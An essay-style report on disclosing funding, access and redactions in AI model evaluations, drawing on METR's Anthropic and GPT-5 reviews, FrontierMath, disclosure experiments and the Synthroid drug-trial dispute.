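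The Canadian AI Safety Institute belongs to an international network of government bodies that study AI measurement, and its guidance is on the website of Canada's industry department, ISED. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists five things evaluators should share at a minimum: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and potential conflicts of interest.

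The Canadian guidance is stronger on measurement. It calls for confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. The guidance also explains which details an evaluator should keep secret and recommends leaving some test questions unpublished so that developers can't train on them.

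ISED is weaker on funding. It asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, but not the amounts paid, any free computing or the developer's right to edit the report. "We have a commercial relationship with Alder AI" would arguably be enough. Conflicts of interest are in its list of minimum items but not in the five "key takeaways" at the top, which are all that some readers will use.

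Audit Cards is the better starting point for that side of the report because it has separate headings for access and review. An evaluator could use its six headings to describe the circumstances of the test and the Canadian list to report the results, then add the amount of funding in dollars.

### Charts and leaderboard rows

People will copy the chart without the page around it, so the disclosure has to be part of the image. One line is enough, such as "Alder AI paid for this test and saw 40 of its 400 questions." The line should be so close to the bars that nobody can crop it out without cutting off part of the chart.

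On a leaderboard, a funding disclosure works better in a column than in a footnote, because when other websites copy the scores into their own tables, their software will usually keep the columns and lose the notes underneath. The downloadable data should have the same column, since many people make new charts from the data and never see the original table.

A leaderboard may need one column for who paid for the test and another for who paid for each run. For example, OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath problems and xAI paid Epoch to assess Grok 4's mathematics, so Grok 4's row would list OpenAI in the first column and xAI in the second. The first column needs an entry for every model, including those whose makers paid nothing, because a sponsor can benefit as much from a rival's low score as from its own high one.

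### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful real case because METR disclosed a great deal about an arrangement that gave Anthropic wide power over the text. Anthropic did not pay METR, so the case concerns access, in-kind support and redactions, which an evaluator needs to disclose even without a fee.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published the results a week later, on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, again with much uncertainty.

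*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. The material included scores for unreleased models, computing figures, internal surveys, and counts of code for Anthropic as a whole and for some of its research teams. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on an agreed range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic declined to provide relevant information in a few cases.

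METR also disclosed that Anthropic's staff had helped with the work. Two of the company's researchers met METR often and spent substantial time on data collection, analysis and feedback. METR believed nobody at Anthropic knew more than they did about measuring the acceleration. Their time was in-kind support, but it could also have influenced the findings, because employees of the measured company did some of the analysis. METR could hardly have avoided this, since outsiders would struggle to make sense of the internal data on their own. The tokens that METR receives from Anthropic and other companies are also in-kind support.

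Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This right was much broader than the "limited redactions" in the embedded-evaluator terms that CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described in October. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used the right and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. METR reported at the top of its post that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Further down, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

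Other evaluators should copy that table. A count of redactions is much less useful. In an earlier review, METR (2026) noted that it had read five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report, but five passages could be five sentences or five pages. When nothing important is missing, one sentence can be enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a sentence saying that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions.

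In November, too much was redacted for disclosure to make up for it. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, and METR wrote in a post on X that because of the redactions "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". This was a bigger problem because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team disagreed about it. Readers can see METR's benchmark estimate that recent progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They have much less evidence for judging the claim that nothing is likely to slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

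Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the day of publication in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing instructions for speeding it up would increase that danger.

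This is a good reason to keep the details from rival developers, but not to keep them from everyone outside METR and Anthropic. The Canadian guidance suggests separate levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Anthropic could have let a government institute or a second evaluator read the full report in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz, who wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting a report, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

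Anthropic can justify more redactions as the findings become more worrying, because the faster its research accelerates, the more valuable its methods are to competitors. A right to redact any non-public information puts no limit on these redactions.

Anthropic did not use its power to suppress all criticism. METR published a companion piece the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

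It is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to go public, and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed, though regulators may not, so a reader can't assume that any bias would have made the acceleration look smaller.

That uncertainty makes it more important that one of METR's evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic, a conflict METR appears to have disclosed itself. One person's hopes could affect the result more here than on a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, because the team was interpreting ambiguous evidence that most readers would never see. A full disclosure of such a conflict could leave out the person's name, but it would give the date the talks began, the parts of the report the person worked on before and after that date, and whether a colleague without the conflict checked those parts.

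Others relayed the financial part of the disclosure fairly well. ETV Bharat and NDTV carried the same news story, which mentions that METR takes no payment but receives access and tokens from companies. McCandlish's statement mentions the access and the redactions but not the tokens.

### GPT-5 and the launch embargo

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 followed an ordinary timetable for a launch embargo. METR had access to the model from 10 July 2025, gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August and published its report when OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

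| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Access to preliminary results | 22 days |
| Preliminary results to release | 6 days |
| Access to release | 28 days |

METR had 17 working days, counting the first and last, before it reported to OpenAI. That is slightly fewer than the 20 or more that AEF-1 later described as often necessary, but far more than the four SecureBio had with Astra.

The public lost very little from this embargo. METR was still working for most of it, and customers could not yet use GPT-5. If METR had published on 1 August, it would have revealed an unreleased product to give the public only six days' notice. The delay would have been harder to defend if OpenAI had postponed the launch for months while its own staff relied on the model, because using a model inside a company carries risks even before launch.

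Sharing preliminary results is a weak point in the procedure, because the company learns roughly how it did while the evaluator is still working. They are still worth sharing, since OpenAI could hardly act on a warning that arrived with the launch. But the evaluator should keep a dated copy of whatever it sends, so it can later show how the final findings differed.

OpenAI's review removed some of the information readers needed for this. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong. They included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and context about the interim report of 1 August. Sato wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list was helpful, but readers could easily miss it in a comment thread, so it belonged in the report, beside METR's note on independence.

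### When the release does not go to plan

A company may publish its score a day or a week ahead of schedule, by accident or because a competitor has just launched something. The evaluator should then publish the funding statement online within the hour, together with the score and the test conditions. It can do this only if it has settled the statement's wording beforehand. The full report can follow as soon as it is ready, with any passages still in dispute blacked out. If the company has quoted only its best figure, the evaluator should publish the others immediately.

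If the funder still refuses to be named, an evaluator whose contract permits disclosure can name it anyway. An evaluator that has signed a secrecy clause should withhold any result that would help the funder, and use the funder's wish for good publicity as leverage to get the clause lifted. Returning the money would not solve the problem, because the funder would still have chosen the subject and perhaps seen the questions, and the clause would probably still apply.

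An evaluator can sometimes make a partial disclosure, such as "One of the five companies in this table paid for the test, and our contract prevents us from naming it." This is better than silence, but it casts suspicion on the four companies that didn't pay. It also prevents readers from looking harder at the sponsor's score. An evaluator should use a partial disclosure only when it has a strong reason to publish before the secrecy ends.

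If a tie to the measured company comes to light after publication, the evaluator should add a dated correction at the top of the page on the day it confirms the tie. The correction should state what the tie was, when it began and how long readers went without knowing. Just adding a line to the acknowledgements would make the page accurate, but nobody who had already read it would find out. The evaluator also has to write to those who repeated the result, starting with the measured company, any leaderboards and the journalists who covered it.

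The evaluator then has to decide whether the result is still valid. Suppose Birch discovers that an employee who scored answers for the Alder test owned Alder shares. The employee judged 40 of the 400 answers and marked 30 of them correct. If those 30 were all wrong, Alder-3's score would fall from 62% to 54.5%. If all 40 were right, it would rise to 64.5%. Birch can publish that range immediately. A colleague can then score the 40 answers again without seeing the first marks or knowing which model wrote the answers. If the employee had designed the test, Birch could not calculate the possible error so simply, and might have to withdraw the result until somebody else had repeated the work.

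### Findings that cannot wait

Delaying a warning can do far more harm than delaying a flattering score. In the first version of the coding example, the evaluator waited until 21 April, 42 days after the launch. Suppose the evaluator had also found a way to make the model plan attacks on hospital networks, and that each day carried a one in 1,000 chance of a serious attack that a warning would have prevented. Over 42 days, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 4%. That risk is too high to justify holding back the warning until the funding statement is complete.

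The missing disclosure also matters less for this sort of finding. Readers need to know about funding mainly because a sponsor might have bought a favourable result, and a company has little reason to pay for evidence that its own product is dangerous. But if a rival secretly funded an alarming report about a company's model, readers should be suspicious of it, so the evaluator should try much harder to name the funder before going public. Until then, it can still warn the people who can fix the problem.

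The evaluator should warn whoever can reduce the danger. If the model is unreleased and only the company can use it, the evaluator should tell the company the same day and give it a short deadline to respond. Publishing at that stage usually wouldn't reduce the danger further. Before telling the company, the evaluator should have a second person repeat the test if that takes hours rather than weeks.

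The evaluator should also tell a government if customers already have the model, if the company does not act by the deadline, or if the danger lies in how the company itself is using the model. It can send a government institute the details that it would keep out of a public report. ISED suggests that evaluators could send methods for breaking a model's safeguards through secure channels to the developer or to government institutions with a role in AI safety. When the evaluator contacts a government, it should disclose its funding unless the contract forbids even confidential disclosure. Officials, like other readers, have to judge the evidence, and telling them about the funding does not make it public.

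An immediate public warning makes sense when people can use it to protect themselves, for example by switching off a coding agent that has been deleting files. It also makes sense when the company and the authorities have both received the finding and done nothing. The evaluator should describe the danger and what users can do about it, but leave out the steps an attacker would need. If it still can't name its funder, it should at least disclose that it has one and give the date when it will publish the name.

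The evaluator should release only the urgent part of a report early. The model's coding score can stay under embargo until the funding statement is ready, even if a warning about hospital networks went out weeks before. Otherwise a company could have flattering scores published without the funding statement because the same report contained an urgent warning.

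## How readers use a funding disclosure, and how to judge a funded measurement

A funding disclosure only helps readers who change their minds because of it. Given a few assumptions, readers can calculate how much a disclosure should change their minds. Experiments on how much it actually does have produced conflicting results.

### The value of knowing who paid

Take the test from the earlier calculation about unpublished results. Half of all systems are good, and the evaluator passes 80% of good systems and 20% of bad ones. Now add some evaluators whose judgement their funder has swayed. They are more lenient, passing 90% of good systems and 60% of bad ones. If 30% of tests are swayed, 1,000 tests would on average produce these passes:

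| Tests | Good systems that pass | Bad systems that pass | Chance that a passing system is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 unswayed | 280 | 70 | 80% |
| 300 swayed | 135 | 90 | 60% |
| All 1,000, if readers cannot tell them apart | 415 | 160 | 72% |

A reader who knows that the evaluator was unswayed should raise their estimate from 50% to 80%, and one who knows that it was swayed should raise it to 60%. A reader who doesn't know should raise it to 72% in both cases. Secrecy therefore makes the reader's estimate 12 percentage points too high when the evaluator was swayed and 8 points too low when it wasn't.

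*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model for economics papers, but averages the two figures by how common each kind of paper is. That would give 74% here. The right figure is a little lower because lenient evaluators run 30% of the tests but give 39% of the passes. Someone who mostly sees good results therefore sees a larger share of swayed tests than 30%.

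Knowing the funder matters much less when a system fails. In this example, a system that fails has a 20% chance of being good, whichever kind of evaluator tested it. The chances match exactly only because of the numbers used here, but a bad score from an evaluator that leans towards the company is usually believable.

### What changes if the assumptions fail

A funding disclosure is most useful when the claim is surprising, as a record score usually is. If 90% of systems are good, a pass raises the chance that a given system is good to 97% when funding hasn't swayed the evaluator and to 93% when it has, so a reader loses little by not knowing which is the case. If only 10% are good, a pass is more surprising, and the figures are 31% and 14%.

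If readers naively believe that no test is swayed, secrecy also doesn't hurt the unswayed evaluator. They give every pass 80%, so the swayed evaluator gains 20 points and nobody else loses any. If readers think 60% of tests are swayed, they give every pass 66%, and unswayed evaluators lose 14 points because of other people's conduct.

A disclosure identifies the funded evaluators, but the assumption that all of them were swayed is the one most likely to fail. Suppose companies fund 600 of the 1,000 tests and sway half of those. A pass from a funded evaluator then means a 68% chance that the system is good. If the evaluator took the money but kept its judgement, the chance is actually 80%. Readers who can't tell which funded evaluators were swayed would put it at 72% if everyone kept their funding secret and 68% if everyone disclosed it, so an unswayed evaluator that takes funding has a selfish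 reason to prefer secrecy.

An evaluator that was not swayed by its funding can recover some of the lost trust by disclosing more than the payment. If it can show that the company had no power to block the report and never saw the test answers, readers have reason to believe the money did not influence the results. If it says only "Alder AI funded this work", readers cannot distinguish it from evaluators that let the sponsor edit their conclusions.

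The arithmetic also assumes that evaluators publish failures as readily as passes, and that having to disclose their funding doesn't change how they behave. There is some evidence against the second assumption.

### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when an adviser has to disclose a conflict of interest. The details below come from Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title. The experiment assigned 147 students to be either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars after seeing the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

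The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers according to how accurate the estimator's guess was, and two groups according to how high it was. In one of those two groups, a note directly under the adviser's suggestion disclosed this incentive to the estimator. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Paid for accuracy, disclosed | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
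|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4. Estimators trusted the suggestions less, but their guesses moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors were larger, and they probably earned less (the difference in pay narrowly missed statistical significance).

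Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behavior. Some may have expected estimators to mark their advice down and raised it to compensate. Others may have felt free to exaggerate because the estimators had been given fair warning, which Cain and colleagues call moral licensing.

The experiment had a flaw that Cain acknowledges. People tend to undervalue jars of coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly marked it down could end up less accurate. The groups were also small, with just over 20 advisers in each. A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, so advisers had a reputation to protect. They still exaggerated more after disclosing, with suggestions about $65,000 above the average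 sale price, compared with about $46,000 without disclosure. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a later version of the experiment with coin jars, in which advisers had reputations to consider. They too concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

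An AI evaluator has less room to exaggerate than an anonymous student guessing what is in a jar. It can't add four points to a score without falsifying data, and it has to sell or explain its work again next year. But it still makes judgement calls, and it might make them a little more in the company's favour if it feels that disclosing the funding has met its obligations to the reader. Fixing the scoring criteria in advance guards against this, and disclosure doesn't reduce the need for it.

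### How much readers discount a funded result

The best-known experiment on readers is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012). The researchers wrote short summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs. They varied the trials' rigour across three levels and named one of two funders, a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no funder at all. Each of 269 physicians read three summaries, which together covered all three levels of rigour and all three funding conditions.

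The physicians could tell good trials from bad ones, and they also reacted strongly to the funder. According to MDedge, the odds that they would say they would prescribe a drug were 32% lower if a company had funded its trial than if the summary named no funder. Poor methods lowered the odds only slightly more, by 36% for a low-rigour trial compared with a medium-rigour one. The share of physicians willing to prescribe fell by less than these percentages. Compared with NIH funding, company funding roughly halved the odds. Company funding lowered their willingness to prescribe about as much for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

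Later experiments with doctors have not consistently replicated this result. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug equally credible whether or not its summary disclosed company funding. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive outcome, a reasonable reaction that does not depend on disclosure.

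These participants all read about imaginary drugs. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,480 real papers and 838 peer reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Peer reviewers are outside experts who advise a journal on what to publish. For more than three years, the researchers randomly chose which reviewers of each paper would receive the authors' conflict-of-interest forms.

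Reviewers who received the disclosure forms gave papers an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. When authors had declared a conflict, the average was 2.96 with the form and 2.85 without it. That difference is the opposite of what a correction for bias would produce, but it is small and could easily be chance. The journal's editors had previously said that a difference of about 0.4 points would change a decision, and the study was large enough to detect one of that size. Most reviewers remembered seeing the form and believed they could correct for a conflict they knew about, but there was no sign in their scores that they had done so.

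This study is the strongest evidence that readers can ignore a disclosure, though it may overstate how often they ignore a worrying one. Many of the declared conflicts were government or charity grants, and only 115 of the papers had commercial funding. Even for those papers, reviewers' scores were nearly the same with the disclosure form (2.88) as without it (2.85). The forms also arrived in a separate email, and the journal hides authors' names, so reviewers couldn't connect a conflict with a person they knew of.

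John and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Kesselheim's because a doctor who reads three summaries with three different funders will notice the funding and know that distrust is the expected response, while a reviewer with one long paper to assess may simply concentrate on the methods. Someone reading about a new AI model is probably more like the reviewer, unless the disclosure appears right beside the score.

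Outside experiments, experts do seem to discount some work by authors with conflicts of interest. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, Leuz, Malani and colleagues studied medical journals that began requiring authors to disclose conflicts. After an author disclosed one, citations to that author's earlier work fell. Experts were also 7% to 16.5% less likely to recommend an article to family doctors if it disclosed a conflict, according to figures that Barrios and colleagues cite.

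People report much larger reactions when a survey asks them directly. Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists and 1,500 members of the American public in autumn 2023. Participants read a finding, said how much they believed it, and then learned of a conflict of interest. These are some of the average changes in trust:

| What participants learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| A company with a stake in the result paid the author $10,000 in consulting fees | −37% |
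| The company paid the author $1 million in consulting fees | −44% |
| A company supplied the data and could review the paper before it came out | −52% |
| A company supplied the data but gave up the right to review the paper | +12% |

A fee a hundred times larger lowered trust in the author by only seven more points. The right to review lowered trust more than either fee did. An evaluator that has won a firm right to publish should therefore say so prominently, particularly to expert readers, since the increase in the bottom row came almost entirely from economists and the public hardly reacted.

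The exact percentages deserve less weight than their order. Participants chose phrases, which the researchers converted into numbers, counting "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" less as 50%. Participants also knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest, and it asked them outright how each disclosure had changed their minds. The researchers have since planned a version that avoids this last problem by showing each person one finding, with or without a disclosure. A January 2026 addendum to the registration, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (2023), sets a target of 20,878 people.

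None of these experiments used AI evaluations, and readers may react differently to those. A benchmark score is a single number, often shown in a chart, and most people who see it have no training in criticising the test behind it.

### Whether the discount is fair

Kesselheim and colleagues were troubled that the physicians in their study had rated large, well-designed trials lower because of who paid for them. They thought that a trial's methods should be the main reason to believe it (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, agreed that doctors should judge the information in the full report. If they don't, a company that pays for an excellent trial gets less for its money, and patients may wait longer for a drug that works.

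In AI, too, readers could reject careful work because a company funded it. Epoch's report on Grok 4, which xAI commissioned, criticised xAI's own charts. A reader who dismisses all company-funded work would dismiss that report along with advertising. Companies might also see less reason to pay for careful evaluations if readers distrust them as much as careless ones.

*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a reply on NEJM's own blog, argues that a summary, or even a full article, can't contain every decision that went into a trial. Researchers may have compared the drug with a weak alternative, or promoted a secondary result because it looked better than the one they had planned to report. Such a trial can still be large, randomised and well run in every way a reader can check, so knowing who paid for it is useful evidence about the parts they can't check.

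The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* partly accepts that argument. If hidden problems are more common in company-funded trials, readers are right to trust those trials less, but a list of scandals doesn't establish how much more common the problems are. Government and charity funders can also have preferences.

 

A fair reader would trust a funded result less only to the extent that the decisions behind it are hidden. AI benchmarks often keep a great deal hidden, including their questions. Funding should therefore reduce a reader's trust more when a benchmark's questions are secret than when its questions, code and model answers are all public.

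In the invented example, a pass raises the reader's confidence in the system from 50% to 80% if the evaluator is unswayed, but only to 60%, a quarter less, if the evaluator is swayed. Barrios and colleagues estimate that their participants valued conflicted papers 39% less on average, and 58% less where a company controlled the data and could review the paper. In the example, any discount above 37.5% would take the reader below the initial 50%, as if passing the test counted against the system. The survey's findings had different starting odds, so the comparison is rough, but some readers probably overreact to conflicts of interest.

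General suspicion also harms honest researchers. Only 2% of the economists in the survey thought academic economists disclose their conflicts appropriately. Hiding the funding would add to that suspicion, so it is better to give readers enough information to tell sound funded work from the rest.

### Five questions to ask

Funding disclosures rarely come with guidance on how to use them. In *Can Data and A.I. Make it Easier to Manage the Impacts*, Dunn asks what a reader is supposed to do with one: "Ignore? Minimise? Trust?" John and colleagues note that reviewers also get no guidance on whether a conflict should lead them to reject a paper or just check its methods more carefully. A reader or journalist can better judge a funded AI measurement by asking five specific questions about it.

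1. Who paid, in money or in kind? A statement that there are no competing interests doesn't settle this. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) found several papers whose authors disclosed industry funding and still declared no competing interests, so it is worth reading the acknowledgements as well.
2. When did the funding become public? If it came out after the result, earlier coverage of the result probably omits it.
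3. Who could block publication? If the company could, the reader should ask how many other results it has kept back.
4. Who saw the questions and answers beforehand? If the company did, its score on questions it had not seen is the one to use.
5. Can anyone else repeat the test? If so, has anyone without a stake in the result done it?

A good answer to the fifth question can make up for bad answers to the others. In the example, a pass from a swayed evaluator leaves a 60% chance that the system is good. If an unswayed evaluator then runs its own test, a second pass raises the chance to 86%, and a fail lowers it to 27%. These figures assume that the two tests make separate mistakes, which would not be true if both evaluators used the same faulty answer key.

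An unanswered question is also worth reporting. A journalist with an hour before a deadline can send all five questions to the evaluator and the company, and report which ones they declined to answer.

### FrontierMath at three dates

The answers for FrontierMath changed considerably in under three months. The table shows what an attentive outsider could have learned at each date.

| Question | 7 November 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 24 January 2025 |
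|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Not disclosed | OpenAI gave "support", of an unstated kind | OpenAI, which commissioned and owned 300 problems |
| When did this become public? | It had not | 43 days after the benchmark, on the day of the o3 score | The ownership, 35 days after the o3 score |
| Who could block publication? | Not disclosed | OpenAI, for its own o3 score | OpenAI for its own score; Epoch could publish its own tests |
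| Who saw the answers? | Apparently only Epoch and its mathematicians | Not disclosed for OpenAI | OpenAI had most of them; Epoch was still finalising the holdout set |
| Can anyone else repeat the test? | Not without the private problems | Not yet, as o3 was unreleased | Epoch could, once it had access to o3 |

Readers had no obvious reason for suspicion in November, because Epoch had run the tests itself and every model, including OpenAI's, did badly. But someone had paid specialists to write hundreds of difficult problems, and a reporter could have asked who. The answer would have mattered later, because the first high score on a benchmark is more impressive when every earlier model has done badly on it.

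Disclosure matters most for claims like OpenAI's in December, when it announced that o3 had scored more than ten times the previous best. A reader who worked through the five questions that day would have found that the company had run the test itself, had supported the benchmark in some way, and could have kept a bad score quiet. A fair news report might have said: "OpenAI, which helped to fund the benchmark, says its new model solved a quarter of the problems. It has not said whether it had seen them." Without accusing anyone of cheating, the report would have alerted readers that OpenAI might have seen the problems, a month before Epoch confirmed that it had.

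By late January, an outside reader had most of the information needed to judge o3's 25% score. It supported treating the score as OpenAI's own figure until Epoch had tested o3 on problems the company had not seen. Epoch's right to publish its own tests counted in the benchmark's favour, but the promised holdout set did not yet add confidence in the score because nobody had tested o3 on it.

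## Sponsored drug trials: disclosure, registration and the right to publish

Medicine is the closest precedent for company-funded AI evaluation, because the maker of a drug usually pays for the trial that measures it. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 894 trial protocols, the plans that researchers submit to an ethics committee before a trial starts. Companies paid the full cost of 526 (59%) of the trials. Researchers who want to test an unapproved drug also need its maker to supply it, much as evaluators need access to an unreleased model. Doctors and journal editors have argued about the consequences of this dependence for decades, and they have measured how well their remedies work.

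### The levothyroxine study

Levothyroxine is a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of its own. One brand, Synthroid, dominated a US market worth about $600 million a year. Its maker claimed that rival versions were not bioequivalent, meaning they did not deliver the same amount of hormone into the blood. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, describes what happened when the company paid a university researcher to test this claim.

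Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, approached Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, in 1987. The year before, Dong had published a letter in which she preferred Synthroid and one other brand to generic versions, and both sides expected Synthroid to do better again. The company gave her $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). In May 1988 she signed a contract under which her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. She assumed the clause was routine. The university's rules forbade it, allowing a sponsor only 30 days to comment and 60 more to file a patent, but nobody in the administration noticed.

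Dong, Hauck and colleagues gave 22 women each of four levothyroxine preparations for at least six weeks, in random order, without knowing which was which. The study ended in December 1990. *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism* reports a relative bioequivalence of 0.95 to 1.07, where 1 means no difference and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts 0.8 to 1.25. Most patients could therefore take any of the four. The team estimated that replacing Synthroid with the alternatives could save $356 million a year.

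Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It complained about how Dong had chosen patients, measured hormone levels and analysed the data, although its representatives had visited about three times a year and it had agreed to the statistical methods. It faulted her for omitting procedures that were never in the protocol. It also alleged ethical breaches, but did not respond when the university asked for specifics. Two university investigations found only minor problems.

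Dong submitted the paper to *JAMA* in April 1994, and the journal accepted it that November. On 13 January 1995, twelve days before publication, she withdrew it. The university's lawyers had told her that because of the clause they would not defend the researchers if Boots sued. Boots's drug business was up for sale, and in March BASF bought it for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll. That July, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data without crediting her team. Contrary to Dong's paper, they concluded that the products were not equivalent. Their lead author was an associate editor of the journal that published the analysis.

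The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the story in April 1996. In November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid, and less than three weeks later Knoll agreed not to block the paper. *JAMA* published it on 16 April 1997 with its content unchanged.

The newspaper named the funder a year before the paper came out, so the disclosure lag was negative. The embargo, however, lasted more than six years. Dong's problem was nearly the reverse of Epoch AI's with FrontierMath.

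In 1999 Knoll settled with a group of US states for $42 million without admitting wrongdoing (Washington State Attorney General, 1999). A class action then provided $87 million for consumers and about $46 million for insurers and other payers, according to the Pink Sheet's *Knoll Synthroid*. Together these payments came to about half of what Dong's team thought the country could save in a single year, so a company that looked only at the money could conclude that the delay had been worth it.

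Some of the scientific objections had merit. The study was small, and Rennie acknowledges that one important hormone measure differed in individual patients even though the averages were similar. *Thyroid Hormone Replacement in Patients Following Thyroidectomy for Thyroid Cancer* reports that specialist societies have consistently criticised the FDA's bioequivalence test and that the American Thyroid Association advises against switching between products. According to RAPS, the FDA later took the view that generic levothyroxine works as well as the brand for patients starting treatment. Disagreements like these are a reason to publish a study and criticise it, as *JAMA* eventually did by printing Knoll's objections in the same issue as the paper.

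### How company funding affects results

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

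Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-funded studies and other studies on most of the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. The company-funded studies were better at keeping people from knowing who had received which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

Part of the gap may arise because companies mainly pay for trials when they already have good reason to think a drug works. Those trials would succeed more often even without pressure on the researchers. But this doesn't explain why the conclusions didn't always match the results. The Cochrane review attributes the gap to an industry bias that the standard checks miss. That seems likely, but a comparison of this kind can't show how much of the 27% is bias.

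The figure is still a useful check on the earlier invented example, which assumed a larger effect than the medical evidence shows. In that example, swayed evaluators passed 75% of systems and unswayed ones 50%, a ratio of 1.5. To match a ratio of 1.27, funded evaluators might pass 85% of good systems and 42% of bad ones. A system they passed would then have a 67% chance of being good, compared with 80% if an unswayed evaluator passed it and 60% if one of the earlier example's swayed evaluators did.

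### Favourable results without false data

A company can get the result it wants without anyone inventing a number, and the levothyroxine dispute shows several ways to do it.

A sponsor can choose a comparison that suits its product. In 1992 two Boots researchers published a study in which Synthroid and a rival brand differed in how the body absorbed them. They gave healthy volunteers large doses and followed them for 48 hours, though the body takes 7.6 days to clear half a dose of levothyroxine. Dong had studied patients for weeks at a time and found no meaningful difference. The FDA called the company's use of the 1992 study misleading, though nobody had to falsify anything to produce the study. An AI company could similarly compare its new model with a rival's that was given much less computing power.

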